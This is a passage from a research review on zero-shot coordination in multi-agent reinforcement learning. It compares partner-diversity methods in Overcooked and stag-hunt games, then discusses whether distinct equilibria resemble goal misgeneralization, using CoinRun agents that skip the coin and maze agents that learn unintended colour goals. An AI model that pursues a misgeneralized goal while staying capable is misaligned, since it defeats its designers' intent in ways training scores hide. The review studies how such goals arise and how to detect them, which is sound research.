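Plain self-play came last in every ranking, which inflates these correlations. A test that put self-play last and ordered the other four methods at random would have an average correlation of 0.5. ZSC-Eval's correlations are much higher in both kitchens, but the comparison covers only those two kitchens and five methods.

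The evaluation may also be circular. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier work for generating training and test partners in the same way, yet they say HSP's training population is built similarly to their own test partners. They also based their software on HSP's code. HSP came first in 13 of their 27 Overcooked comparisons, and MEP came first in eight. HSP may have done well because hidden rewards produce better agents, or because its agents had already practised with partners much like those in the test.

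HSP also came first with people in Counter Circuit, which suggests that its advantage isn't purely circular. In Coordination Ring, it came second on ZSC-Eval and third with people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes careful manual work and that the resulting partners may not represent those an agent will meet. If the designers of the training and test partners overlook the same habit, an agent can score well without having encountered it.

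Researchers still often test agents with partners that resemble those in training. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 varied self-play partners and tests with a separate population produced by the same procedure and a model of human play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests with agents trained on randomly shaped rewards. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects 12 test partners per kitchen from 60 candidates, much as ZSC-Eval does. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests with cross-play and a model of human play, but also with recruited people, whose habits don't depend on which events a researcher chose to reward.

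## Does a more varied population help with unseen partners?

Fictitious co-play, hidden-utility self-play and the entropy bonus all rest on the claim that an agent that trains with more varied partners will do better with partners it has never met. The argument is that a more varied population is more likely to contain a partner similar to a new one, in which case the agent will already have practised how to play with it.

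### What coverage can and can't do

If a convention turns up in a share q of training runs, a population of n separately trained partners lacks it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In one *PopGen* game, for example, two agents must meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. If each self-play run settled on a landmark at random, a population of four would cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.7 landmarks on average. The researchers trained five such populations, which covered 2.8 on average. This is about what chance alone would give, though the researchers describe it as collapse onto a few conventions.

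Covering all four landmarks with 95% probability would take 16 runs. Having the same chance of including a convention that only one run in a hundred learns would take 299. If the game's reward steers every run away from a way of playing, as it did with tomato soup in Distant Tomato, more runs will not produce it.

Coverage also helps only if the agent can tell which kind of partner it has. In ten rounds of the driving game with a partner who never changes sides, an agent that has only met left-hand drivers scores 10 with a left-hand driver and 0 with a right-hand driver, for an average of 5. An agent that has trained with both can guess in the first round and match its partner from then on, for an average of 9.5. In a single round, both agents average 0.5, so the varied training doesn't help.

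Researchers have reported some strong results in favour of the claim that a more varied population helps an agent work with unseen partners. They have also reported cases where a clearly more varied population produced a worse agent under the same training, which casts doubt on the claim. In other reported cases, agents got the same benefit without varied partners, which makes the claim much less interesting.

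### Partners written as code

The best recent evidence for the claim comes from *PopGen*, which uses language models to invent the partners. Its researchers argue that earlier measures of variety count two chefs as different if they walk different routes, even when both only carry onions. They describe each way of playing in words instead, then turn the words into a program:

1. Gemini 3 Flash writes more descriptions than it needs, then merges them into the best set.
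2. The same model writes a Python program for each description.
3. The program plays several episodes, and the model judges from screenshots and game records how many of them match the description. This share is the program's adherence.
4. If adherence is too low, Gemini 3 Pro suggests corrections and the first model tries again, up to five times in all.

The final agent then trains with these fixed programs, most often with those it does worst with, as in MEP. The researchers tested it in four games: the landmark game, a foraging game in which some food is too heavy for one agent, a hunting game and one Overcooked kitchen. The hunting game is a form of stag hunt, with rabbits that one agent can catch and stags that need both. For each game, the researchers specified four scripted test partners without using language models. The table gives the agent's average score with the four partners,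 with its lowest score in brackets.

| Training population | Landmarks | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen programs | 1.70 (1.41) | 0.87 (0.76) | 1.59 (1.33) | 121 (31) |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 (1.40) | 0.59 (0.49) | 1.02 (0.64) | 86 (11) |
| MEP | 1.45 (0.62) | 0.72 (0.68) | 1.30 (0.98) | 34 (2) |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.73) | 1.27 (1.07) | 41 (0) |
| Self-play agents | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.71) | 1.21 (1.04) | 63 (0) |

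The PopGen agent had the highest average score in all four games and scored highest with 14 of the 16 test partners. It led the next method by 7% in foraging and 22% in hunting. Its leads in the other two games are less certain because results varied a lot among the five runs. In the hunting game, it outscored every other method both with a partner that only chases stags (1.81) and with one that only chases rabbits (1.38).

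Most of the PopGen agent's total score in Overcooked came from one partner, a chef who fills and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen scored 341 with this chef, about 70% of its total across all four partners. With the other three, it averaged 47, while the CoMeDi agent averaged 88. CoMeDi did much better with the two partners who serve soup but never fetch onions.

The comparison populations in this kitchen were also weak. The researchers recorded what 20 self-play agents did with copies of themselves, and for every agent, deliveries rounded to 0% of the steps completed. The agents mostly carried onions, so an agent that trains with them rarely needs to fetch an onion itself. This is a failure of coverage, but longer training might have fixed it without any new source of variety.

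A second experiment varied the number of distinct programs while keeping the amount of training the same. Each population had eight places, filled with copies if there were fewer than eight programs. With one or two programs, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, and its highest average was 39. Adding the fourth program raised the average score by 34%, but adding more programs raised it little further.

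The researchers' measure of variety, the average distance between the descriptions, also levelled off at four programs. They conclude that the first few programs already cover most of the game. If the measure includes the copies, they would account for some of the levelling. In a population of eight, the share of pairs containing two different programs is 0% with one program, 86% with four and 100% with eight, however the programs behave. Judging by the scores, which don't have this problem, four well-chosen partners seem to be enough for this kitchen and these tests, far fewer than the 36 that hidden-utility self-play used.

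### Code compared with rewards

*PopGen* also bears on whether rewards are a good way to produce varied partners. The researchers had the language model write a reward function for each of the same descriptions, then trained a neural network on each function. On starting positions that the model had not used for corrections, adherence averaged 43% for these partners and 66% for the programs. The difference was largest in foraging (12.5% versus 61%) and small in the hunting game (71% versus 74%).

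A reward function specifies behaviour indirectly, since an agent may learn some other way to earn the reward. The final agents that had trained with programs scored higher in all four games. Making a program takes about 8 seconds, compared with 48 minutes of training.

This comparison used rewards aimed at particular behaviours, so it doesn't show that random rewards make worse partners. Random search has no description to follow, and it can work even if only some of its draws produce useful partners, because it can filter out the rest. The test also favours the programs, because the test partners are themselves short programs with one fixed role each. The researchers didn't test their agents with people.

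### When more variety made coordination worse

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tried to build the most varied Overcooked population they could, but got the worst final agent. Their paper is in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used quality diversity, a family of search methods that look for the best example of each kind of behaviour instead of a single best solution. The search sorted teams into 1,000 cells by how many onions and dishes they picked up and how many ingredients they put in pots, and looked for the highest-scoring team for each cell.

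They compared this population with four existing ones in six kitchens, using the same training for every final agent. The table shows three of their measures:

- **Skill variance** is how much the partners' scores differ.
- **Event dispersion** is how widely the partners spread out in the number of times they do each job.
- **Partner modelling** is how many points the final agent loses when a different training partner takes over halfway through the game. An agent that has formed expectations about its partner should suffer from the switch.

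The last column is the normalized ZSC-Eval score with unseen partners.

| Population | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Partner modelling | Score with unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious co-play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

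The score has a rank correlation of −0.4 with event dispersion, 0.3 with skill variance and 0.7 with partner modelling. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population is useful if it helps the agent learn to read its partners, and that more variety doesn't guarantee this. The negative figure for quality diversity suggests that its agent learned one way of playing and used it with every partner.

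The result refutes the claim that more variety is always better, but only weakly supports the proposed explanation. With five populations, a random ordering would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The negative correlation for event dispersion depends on a single population, quality diversity, and becomes 0.2 without it.

The partner-modelling measure also counts raw points, so an agent that scores well can lose more points from a switch. This may explain part of the measure's correlation with the final score. ZSC-Eval's test partners also resemble those of hidden-utility self-play, so that population may again have had an advantage.

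The quality-diversity partners differed from the others in how they were made as well as in their variety. All of them started from one trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of its network. Partners made this way may do different amounts of each job without responding sensibly to a teammate. An agent training with them has little reason to learn who its partner is if nothing it does changes how well that partner plays.

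CoMeDi, which rewards partners for being incompatible with one another, also had mixed results. In *PopGen*'s tests, it came second in the landmark game and in Overcooked but last in foraging and hunting. Its final agent learns differently from the others, through self-play and by imitating recordings of the population, so its weak results may not be due to the population. In Overcooked, the agent averaged 313 with its training partners, the highest of any method, and 86 with the scripted partners, which may behave in ways that its varied population didn't cover.

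### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, used no partner population. Their agent trains only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time. A generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, dishes and serving points at random, which gives about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. The agent never trains in the five original kitchens.

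In a small game that illustrates the idea, two agents must stand on opposite green squares. If the squares never move, one training run may learn "I go up and you go down" and another may learn the reverse, and either solves the game. When the squares and starting positions change in every episode, no fixed route works, so the agent has to look at where the squares and its partner are. On a new layout, with partners from other runs, an agent trained this way scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.955.

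The advantage shrank when the game had more than one solution. In a version with a pair of pink squares as well as the green pair, the agent scored 0.40 with new partners, compared with 0.25 for fictitious co-play and 0.08 for ordinary self-play. Moving the goals stops agents from relying on conventions about where to go, but they still have to agree on a colour.

In Overcooked, every method used 3 billion training steps. Agents trained across multiple kitchen layouts averaged 130.5 in cross-play on the five original layouts, ahead of fictitious co-play agents trained on those layouts. On 100 newly generated layouts, agents trained on only one layout scored zero. Extra training on one of the original layouts raised scores on that layout but lowered them on the new ones.

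Jha and colleagues varied both partners and kitchens using E3T, a 2023 method in which the training partner is a copy of the agent that sometimes acts at random. When the partner acted randomly half the time, the cross-play score on the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect that combining noisy partners with changing kitchens requires a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that cross-environment co-play, which combines the two kinds of diversity, works. It uses the two stages of fictitious co-play instead of random actions, with six self-play agents and their checkpoints as partners, and runs both stages across many kitchens. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

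The paper shows that changing the environment doesn't stop conventions from forming. In Coordination Ring, among agents trained across kitchens, some started clockwise from a given position and others anticlockwise. In a foraging game with two goals, where both agents must stand on the same one, the single-partner method scored about half as much as the combined method when both the partner and the goal positions were new.

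In Overcooked, the combined method had the best average cross-play on the original kitchens and on 100 new ones. Performance dropped clearly when the researchers removed the prediction task, so the variety of training partners can't explain the whole result. These partners were also the least varied on a measure of how differently partners would act in the same situation. The average was 0.30 for this population, 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi, where zero means that all partners would act alike.

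### Blocking states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce variety by altering the reward, which makes their method a close relative of reward randomization. They pick a state of the game and penalize the partner for being near it:

altered reward = r − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε)

Here r is the game's reward, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A chef who would normally walk clockwise past a pot may now have to go the other way. The method takes its blocked states from those the agents have already visited, so nobody has to list the events that matter.

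Some states are essential, such as picking up a plate, and a partner that avoids them is useless. The method estimates how much value the team loses from blocking each state and chooses states with larger losses less often. Late in training, a state with an estimated loss of 3 units is about 5% as likely to be chosen as one with no loss. The final agent trains on the game's own reward, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with a partner that avoids some state.

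Tang and colleagues couldn't get one policy to behave differently for different reward weights in Agar.io. Here a single network receives the blocked state as an input and learns to play around it. But the games are much smaller, and a blocked state usually calls for a detour rather than a new equilibrium.

The clearest result comes from a game in which four agents must spread out over four goals. There are 24 ways to assign agents to goals, so separate runs rarely produce the same assignment. State blocking averaged 957 in cross-play, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play and 77 for ordinary self-play, although all three scored above 980 with their own partners.

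Results in Overcooked were also strong. The table gives cross-play scores from four kitchens.

| | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| Training across kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

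State blocking beats the next best method by 13% to 81%. Some of that gain comes from its agents being better at the game overall, even with familiar partners. In Counter Circuit, they scored 246 with their own partners, compared with 158 for ordinary self-play. Kang and colleagues also tuned the penalty size and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using results from the same kitchens, which gives their method some advantage.

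Training across kitchens does worse than fictitious co-play in three of these four kitchens, the reverse of Jha and colleagues' overall result. The baselines were trained for 30 million steps here and 3 billion in Jha and colleagues' study. Rankings in this field evidently depend on such choices, and a lead that one group reports over its own baselines may not hold when another group runs the comparison.

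Tests on individual parts of the method show that the agent gained from partners that were different but still competent, and did worse when the differences interfered with the task. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the partners that avoid states, to 69 without the ordinary partners, and to 119 when blocked states were chosen without regard to their cost. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best, and blocking more lowered the score.

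### Adapting to partners or knowing more situations

Varied partners show the agent different habits and also lead it into situations that its usual partner would never create. Gessler and colleagues raised cross-play scores by widening the range of starting situations, without adding any new partners. Their result and those from training across kitchens suggest that varied situations can help on their own. A high cross-play score in the standard kitchens may therefore reflect broad knowledge of the kitchen and very little adaptation to the partner.

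With the scripted chefs in *PopGen*, an agent has to serve soup for one partner and fetch onions for another. This seems more demanding, but both players see the whole kitchen, so the agent could simply respond to an empty pot or a finished soup without forming any view of its partner.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* offers the best evidence that some agents do adapt. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's memory whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The classifier couldn't do this with the memory of an agent that had trained in different kitchens but only with itself.

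The agent also acted on the difference. In one situation, it held an onion while a nearer pot contained one onion and a farther pot contained two. With a well-trained partner, it used the nearer pot, since the partner would probably bring the last onion. With a beginner, it filled the farther pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. In all five kitchens, its choices in identical situations depended on the partner's level more than chance would explain. This shows adaptation to skill, but the researchers acknowledge that the agent's memory doesn't capture a partner's specific intentions.

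Retraining the final agent without memory, on the same partners, would test adaptation more directly. If it did just as well, knowledge of the current situation would be enough. Jha and colleagues tried removing memory from their method, but the agent failed to learn even the game with green squares, so the comparison couldn't isolate adaptation. OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues built as a harder test, limits what each player can see. A player then has to learn what it can't see from its partner's actions, and familiarity with the kitchen should matter less.

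### Results with people

Three of these groups also tested their agents with people, who don't come from any training population.

| Study | People | What varied in training | Kitchens tested | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Kitchens | 2 | Above fictitious co-play, below E3T |
| Cross-environment co-play | 73 | Partners and kitchens | 2 | Highest of six methods |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Blocked states | 5 | Highest of seven methods |

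The E3T agent had trained in the two kitchens, which Jha and colleagues' agent had never seen. People still rated the agents trained across kitchens above the others, finding them more adaptable and less frustrating. They also collided with these agents less often. Jha and colleagues think that giving way may have lowered the agents' scores, because an agent that gives way to a person with a poor plan will help carry it out.

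Cross-environment co-play scored higher than the method that varies only kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable and less of a nuisance than the other agents. That study left out E3T, so it can't show whether adding partners closes the gap that Jha and colleagues found. Kang and colleagues compared their method, state blocking, with both E3T and the method that varies only kitchens, and it beat both in every kitchen. Its teams also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for working smoothly together. Nobody has yet compared state blocking with cross-environment co-play.

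In these studies, people benefited from several kinds of variety, including one that involved no new partners. Variety that came only from random seeds did worst most consistently. Differences in what partners do for the team helped most with scripted specialists, raising a score of zero to a usable one. Measured variety predicts these results poorly. The most varied population in Hedayatian and colleagues' comparison produced the worst agent, and state blocking did better when it limited variety to keep its partners competent. For reward randomization, choosing which partners to keep therefore matters at least as much as the number of rewards drawn.

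## Are distinct equilibria like distinct learned goals?

Two agents trained on the same stag hunt can learn different habits, one hunting stags and the other catching hares. An observer might conclude that they had learned to want different things. AI safety researchers study a problem that looks similar, in which an agent does well in training but has learned a goal its designers didn't intend. If the two problems work the same way, methods that uncover hidden equilibria might also help uncover hidden goals.

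### An agent that runs past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place.

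This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but earns a low reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. Its learned goal is whatever it pursues across situations, rather than its behaviour in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses the coin example, and distinguishes this problem from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model a goal that is a poor proxy for what they want. The CoinRun failure was not misspecification, because the reward was correct.

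A test score can hide the problem by suggesting partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed randomly. A baseline agent, used to measure how often an agent gets the coin just by passing through, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Training on situations that separate the two goals makes the problem less likely. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%.

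### How much learned goals vary between runs

In the stag hunt, the random starting point helps determine which equilibrium a pair reaches. Chance mattered less in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where agents trained from different seeds behaved consistently. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

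Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. When the alternative was a red line, most of 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem. When it was a green line, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, even though they differed only in their random seed.

The agents see an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking in either the red grid or the green one, and both methods work perfectly in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on green went on to prefer the green line, while those relying on red preferred the gem. In a follow-up test, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred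 the gem to the red line. They also found rare exceptions. Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

What an agent learned earlier also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape, or two different ones in turn, then let them choose between pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will choose. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the pairs held out from fitting. Most of the agents' preferences were therefore consistent, although the training reward didn't require this.

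Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Here is a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn, and training on an object raises its features equally until the object is worth 1:

1. Training on a red cross makes "red" worth 1/2 and "cross" worth 1/2.
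2. The agent then trains on a red diamond, which is already worth 1/2 for being red. The missing 1/2 is shared between its two features, so "red" rises to 3/4 and "diamond" to 1/4.
3. "Cross" is still worth 1/2, because nothing in the second stage lowered it.

This agent would choose a blue cross over a blue diamond, even though it last trained on diamonds. If the two training stages were reversed, it would choose the blue diamond. Order usually mattered less than this example suggests, since a version of the model that leaves out order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of chance.

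Other recent work measures differences between training runs, but not whether the runs learned different goals. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that policies trained under identical conditions can behave in qualitatively different ways, using a simulated running cheetah as an example. But two different gaits can serve the same goal of running fast. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares how language models trained from different seeds predict text. The models' predictions grew apart during training, then became more similar again in larger models but not in smaller ones. The seed may therefore have less effect on the predictions of larger models.

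### The case for the comparison

The analogy is that one training signal allows several solutions, the details of the training run decide which one an agent learns, and the difference may become visible only in a new situation. This is an argument, not an established result. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes correspondences that hold by definition, those that a theorem supports, and structural analogies, in which two things share a form but the match fails or needs extra assumptions. The comparison between equilibria and learned goals can only be a structural analogy, so it is useful only where their parts match.

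Basins of attraction are one such part. Policy gradient reaches Hare from most starting points because Hare is the better choice against an unreliable partner. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals because these can be simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that training can favour a simple policy over a better but more complex one until the agent has enough data, and that goal misgeneralization may be an example. But more data of the same kind could eventually favour the complex policy, whereas more rounds with a partner who plays Hare only reinforce Hare.

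Cross-play also resembles a level with a randomly placed coin, since both test a trained policy in a situation it didn't encounter in training. Low cross-play scores may come from unfamiliar situations or sabotage rather than a clash of conventions, and a low score on a new level may mean that the agent has lost its skills rather than learned the wrong goal. To check for lost skills, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well agents achieve the substitute goal on levels that distinguish it from the intended one. An agent that does badly at the intended goal but well at the substitute is still capable.

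Altered rewards are the most practical part of the analogy. If training on the original reward always leads to one solution, training on a different reward may lead to another. This works for goals insofar as researchers can give an agent almost any reward. But RPG also has to choose among the policies it has trained, which it does by scoring them in the original game. A pair that hunts stags earns four times as much there as a pair that catches hares. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the end score about the same, so RPG would have no basis for choosing between them. Researchers would first need a level where the two agents score differently, which they could then add to the training set.

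### Where it breaks down

The difference in scores seriously weakens the analogy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. It proves that an agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. Seeking the coin and running to the end come close to meeting this definition when the coin is always at the end, but Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare are easy to tell apart in training by their payoffs.

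Some misgeneralized goals aren't exactly equivalent to the intended goal in training either. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned a reward for every chest they opened and needed a key for each one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward. Collecting keys had been a useful step towards opening chests in training, but agents still had to open the chests to earn the reward.

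Different equilibria can also serve the same goal. Drivers who keep left and drivers who keep right both want to arrive safely. In Monster-Hunt, agents that wait in a corner and agents that chase the monster are both trying to catch it together. A stag hunter and a hare hunter may both be maximizing the same payoffs but expect different things of their partners. An equilibrium is a property of a group of policies, while a learned goal is supposed to explain what one policy does in many situations.

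The partner's behavior also keeps an equilibrium in place. Hare is the best choice only while the partner is likely to play Hare, so a player who can adapt has a reason to switch to Stag once the partner reliably plays Stag. The CoinRun agent keeps running to the right because nothing in training made this a mistake, not because of what another player does.

Garrido-Merchán explains that other players can correctly be treated as part of the environment while their policies stay fixed, but not while they are learning. So once a partner has settled on Hare, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. An agent that maximizes the game's score and one that likes hares have the same optimal policy there, so the environment doesn't distinguish between their goals. The Hare equilibrium is therefore more like the set of levels with the coin at the end than like the goal of running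 to the right, because it determines which situations the agent meets but not which of several goals it learns in them.

### Do conventions fit better?

Conventions avoid the problem of unequal scores. In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, matching on action 1 and matching on action 2 score the same, and we can't tell which convention a pair has learned until players from different runs meet. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents are similar. Looking for red and looking for green work equally well in training, the seed influences which one an agent learns, and the difference appears only with new objects.

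The comparison fits CoinRun less well. In the three-action game, actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so nothing biases training toward either, and repeating it with new seeds would find both conventions. In CoinRun, agents learn to go to the end of the level every time they are trained, presumably because this is easier, so repeating the training could easily miss the intended goal. In this respect CoinRun is more like the stag hunt, where nearly every training run reaches Hare.

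The remedies differ for the same reason. High entropy regularization stops agents from choosing arbitrarily between interchangeable actions, but it gives them no reason to prefer coins to the ends of levels. Even red and green weren't fully interchangeable for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, because the mazes' textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of the two colours.

A conflict between two players' conventions also doesn't show that either player is wrong. People who drive on the left and people who drive on the right each do well among drivers who use the same side. But a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin fails by its designers' standard, regardless of who else is in the game.

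### Testing what a Hare player has learned

If an agent's behavior in equilibrium is consistent with several goals, changing its partner should help to reveal which one it has. Suppose an agent has always played Hare with a partner who also plays Hare, and researchers then pair it with partners who play Stag with probability q. With the standard payoffs, an agent that maximizes its expected payoff in each round switches to Stag once q exceeds 11/12, the point where both actions have the same expected payoff.

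Suppose the agent values a hare at 5 whatever its partner does, and values the outcomes of Stag as before. Stag gives it at most 4, even when the partner is certain to play Stag, so it never switches. The two agents therefore behave the same unless q is above 11/12.

Researchers would have to freeze the agent's policy before running this test. If training continued with the original payoffs and a reliable partner, policy gradient updates would push the agent towards Stag whatever it had valued before.

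The test detects large differences in values more easily than small ones. An agent that values every hare at 3 switches at 13/14, or 92.9%, compared with 91.7% for an agent that uses the real payoffs. The two agents would act differently only with partners in that narrow range.

The agent also needs time to learn how likely its partner is to hunt. If it starts by treating every value of q as equally likely, then after n hunts in a row it estimates the chance of another as (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is above 11/12 only after 11 hunts, so the agent would play Hare throughout a ten-round game. If it had already seen the same partner play Hare 100 times, and assumed that the partner's odds never change, it would need 1,111 hunts in a row. These figures leave out any benefit from hunting to encourage the partner. An agent that keeps playing Hare may therefore just have a low estimate of q.

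The other possibility is that the agent has no goal in the relevant sense and repeats a fixed habit. In the one-round stag hunt, a policy is a single probability that takes no information about the partner as input, so it can't respond to the partner's behavior. A neural network in a longer game could respond, but training only with partners who play Hare would not reward it for learning to.

Langosco and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition, which separates goal-directed policies, called agents, from fixed ones, called devices. They compare how probable the observed behaviour τ is under each explanation:

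p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The sums run over possible reward functions R and fixed policies d, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns a low reward in the new situation and its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

A preference for hares and a fixed habit would both lead a policy to always play Hare, so that behavior alone can't distinguish them. To help tell them apart, researchers could also move the hares in a grid version of the stag hunt.

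| What the policy learned | Usual partner | Partner who nearly always hunts | Usual partner, hares moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| To maximize the game's score | Catches hares | Hunts the stag | Finds the hares |
| To catch hares | Catches hares | Catches hares | Finds the hares |
| To repeat a fixed route | Catches hares | Catches hares | Goes to the old places |

More flexible habits are harder to rule out. Tit-for-tat, which Tang and colleagues' adaptive agent learned in the repeated stag hunt, also hunts with a partner who nearly always hunts. It can be recognized by pairing it with a partner who hunts half the time, because it then hunts in about half the rounds, whereas an agent that maximizes its payoff in each round doesn't hunt once it has a good estimate of q.

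### Every policy fits some reward

Finding a reward that explains a policy does very little to settle the question, because such a reward always exists. Lemma 5.1 of *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows that for any policy whose choices depend only on the current state, and not on what its partner has done before, there is a hidden reward that makes the policy part of a Nash equilibrium with a partner who maximizes the game's score.

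Under the ordinary definition of an equilibrium, any policy can be part of one if the player's hidden reward is zero for everything. Every policy is then a best response for that player, so the partner only has to play a best response to the chosen policy.

The paper's own proof avoids this trivial answer by adding an entropy bonus, which makes a player with no preferences choose at random. It works as follows:

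1. Take the policy π and let the partner learn a best response to it under the game's score.
2. Hold the partner fixed and treat it as part of the environment, which leaves a single-agent problem.
3. In every state, choose any reward b for the action that π takes most often.
4. Set the rewards for the other actions so that π is exactly the policy that a player with this entropy bonus would learn.

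In a game with a single decision, the last step gives

R(a) = b + α log(π(a)/π(a*))

where a* is the most likely action and α is the size of the entropy bonus. Take a player who chooses Stag 90% of the time, and let α be 1. Stag then gets a reward of b, and Hare gets b + log(1/9), or about b − 2.2. Any value of b gives the same behaviour. In longer games, researchers can choose b separately for every state, so a single policy fits infinitely many rewards. (The logarithm is undefined for an action that the policy never takes, so strictly the construction needs every action to have some chance.)

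The lemma was meant to show that hidden rewards can produce any partner of this kind, and it is useful for that. It can't show that a policy has a goal, because it also supplies a reward for a policy that presses buttons at random. A goal has to predict behaviour beyond the behaviour researchers inferred it from. Brown and Young's scores met this requirement by predicting choices between pairs of objects that were not used to fit them.

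### Why one partner isn't enough

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is harder in games because a player's reward depends on everyone's actions, while its policy determines only its own actions. Rewards in games generally can't be identified without further assumptions.

One helpful assumption is that each player's reward is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other player's. Under this assumption, switching from Hare to Stag would gain or lose the same amount whatever the partner did, so one action would always be better. In the standard stag hunt, switching gains 1 point if the partner plays Stag and loses 11 if the partner plays Hare. The assumption therefore excludes all stag hunts, along with any other game in which a player's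 best action depends on its partner's.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead looks for the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and gives conditions under which the reward can be determined. Its results are for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so they don't directly apply to a stag hunt.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) studied games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with noisy choices. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward well enough to choose a good policy. They proved that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy can't guarantee this, even with unlimited data, because two rewards can produce the same responses to that policy but very different responses to another.

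The stag hunt shows how this happens. If a player makes logit choices with a known precision λ, its log-odds of choosing Stag are λ(12q − 11). By comparison, a player who gets 5 points for Hare and nothing for Stag, whatever the partner does, always has log-odds of −5λ. The table gives each player's chance of choosing Stag when λ is 0.2.

| | Partner never hunts | Partner hunts half the time | Partner always hunts |
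|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard payoffs** | 10% | 27% | 55% |
| **5 points for Hare, 0 for Stag** | 27% | 27% | 27% |

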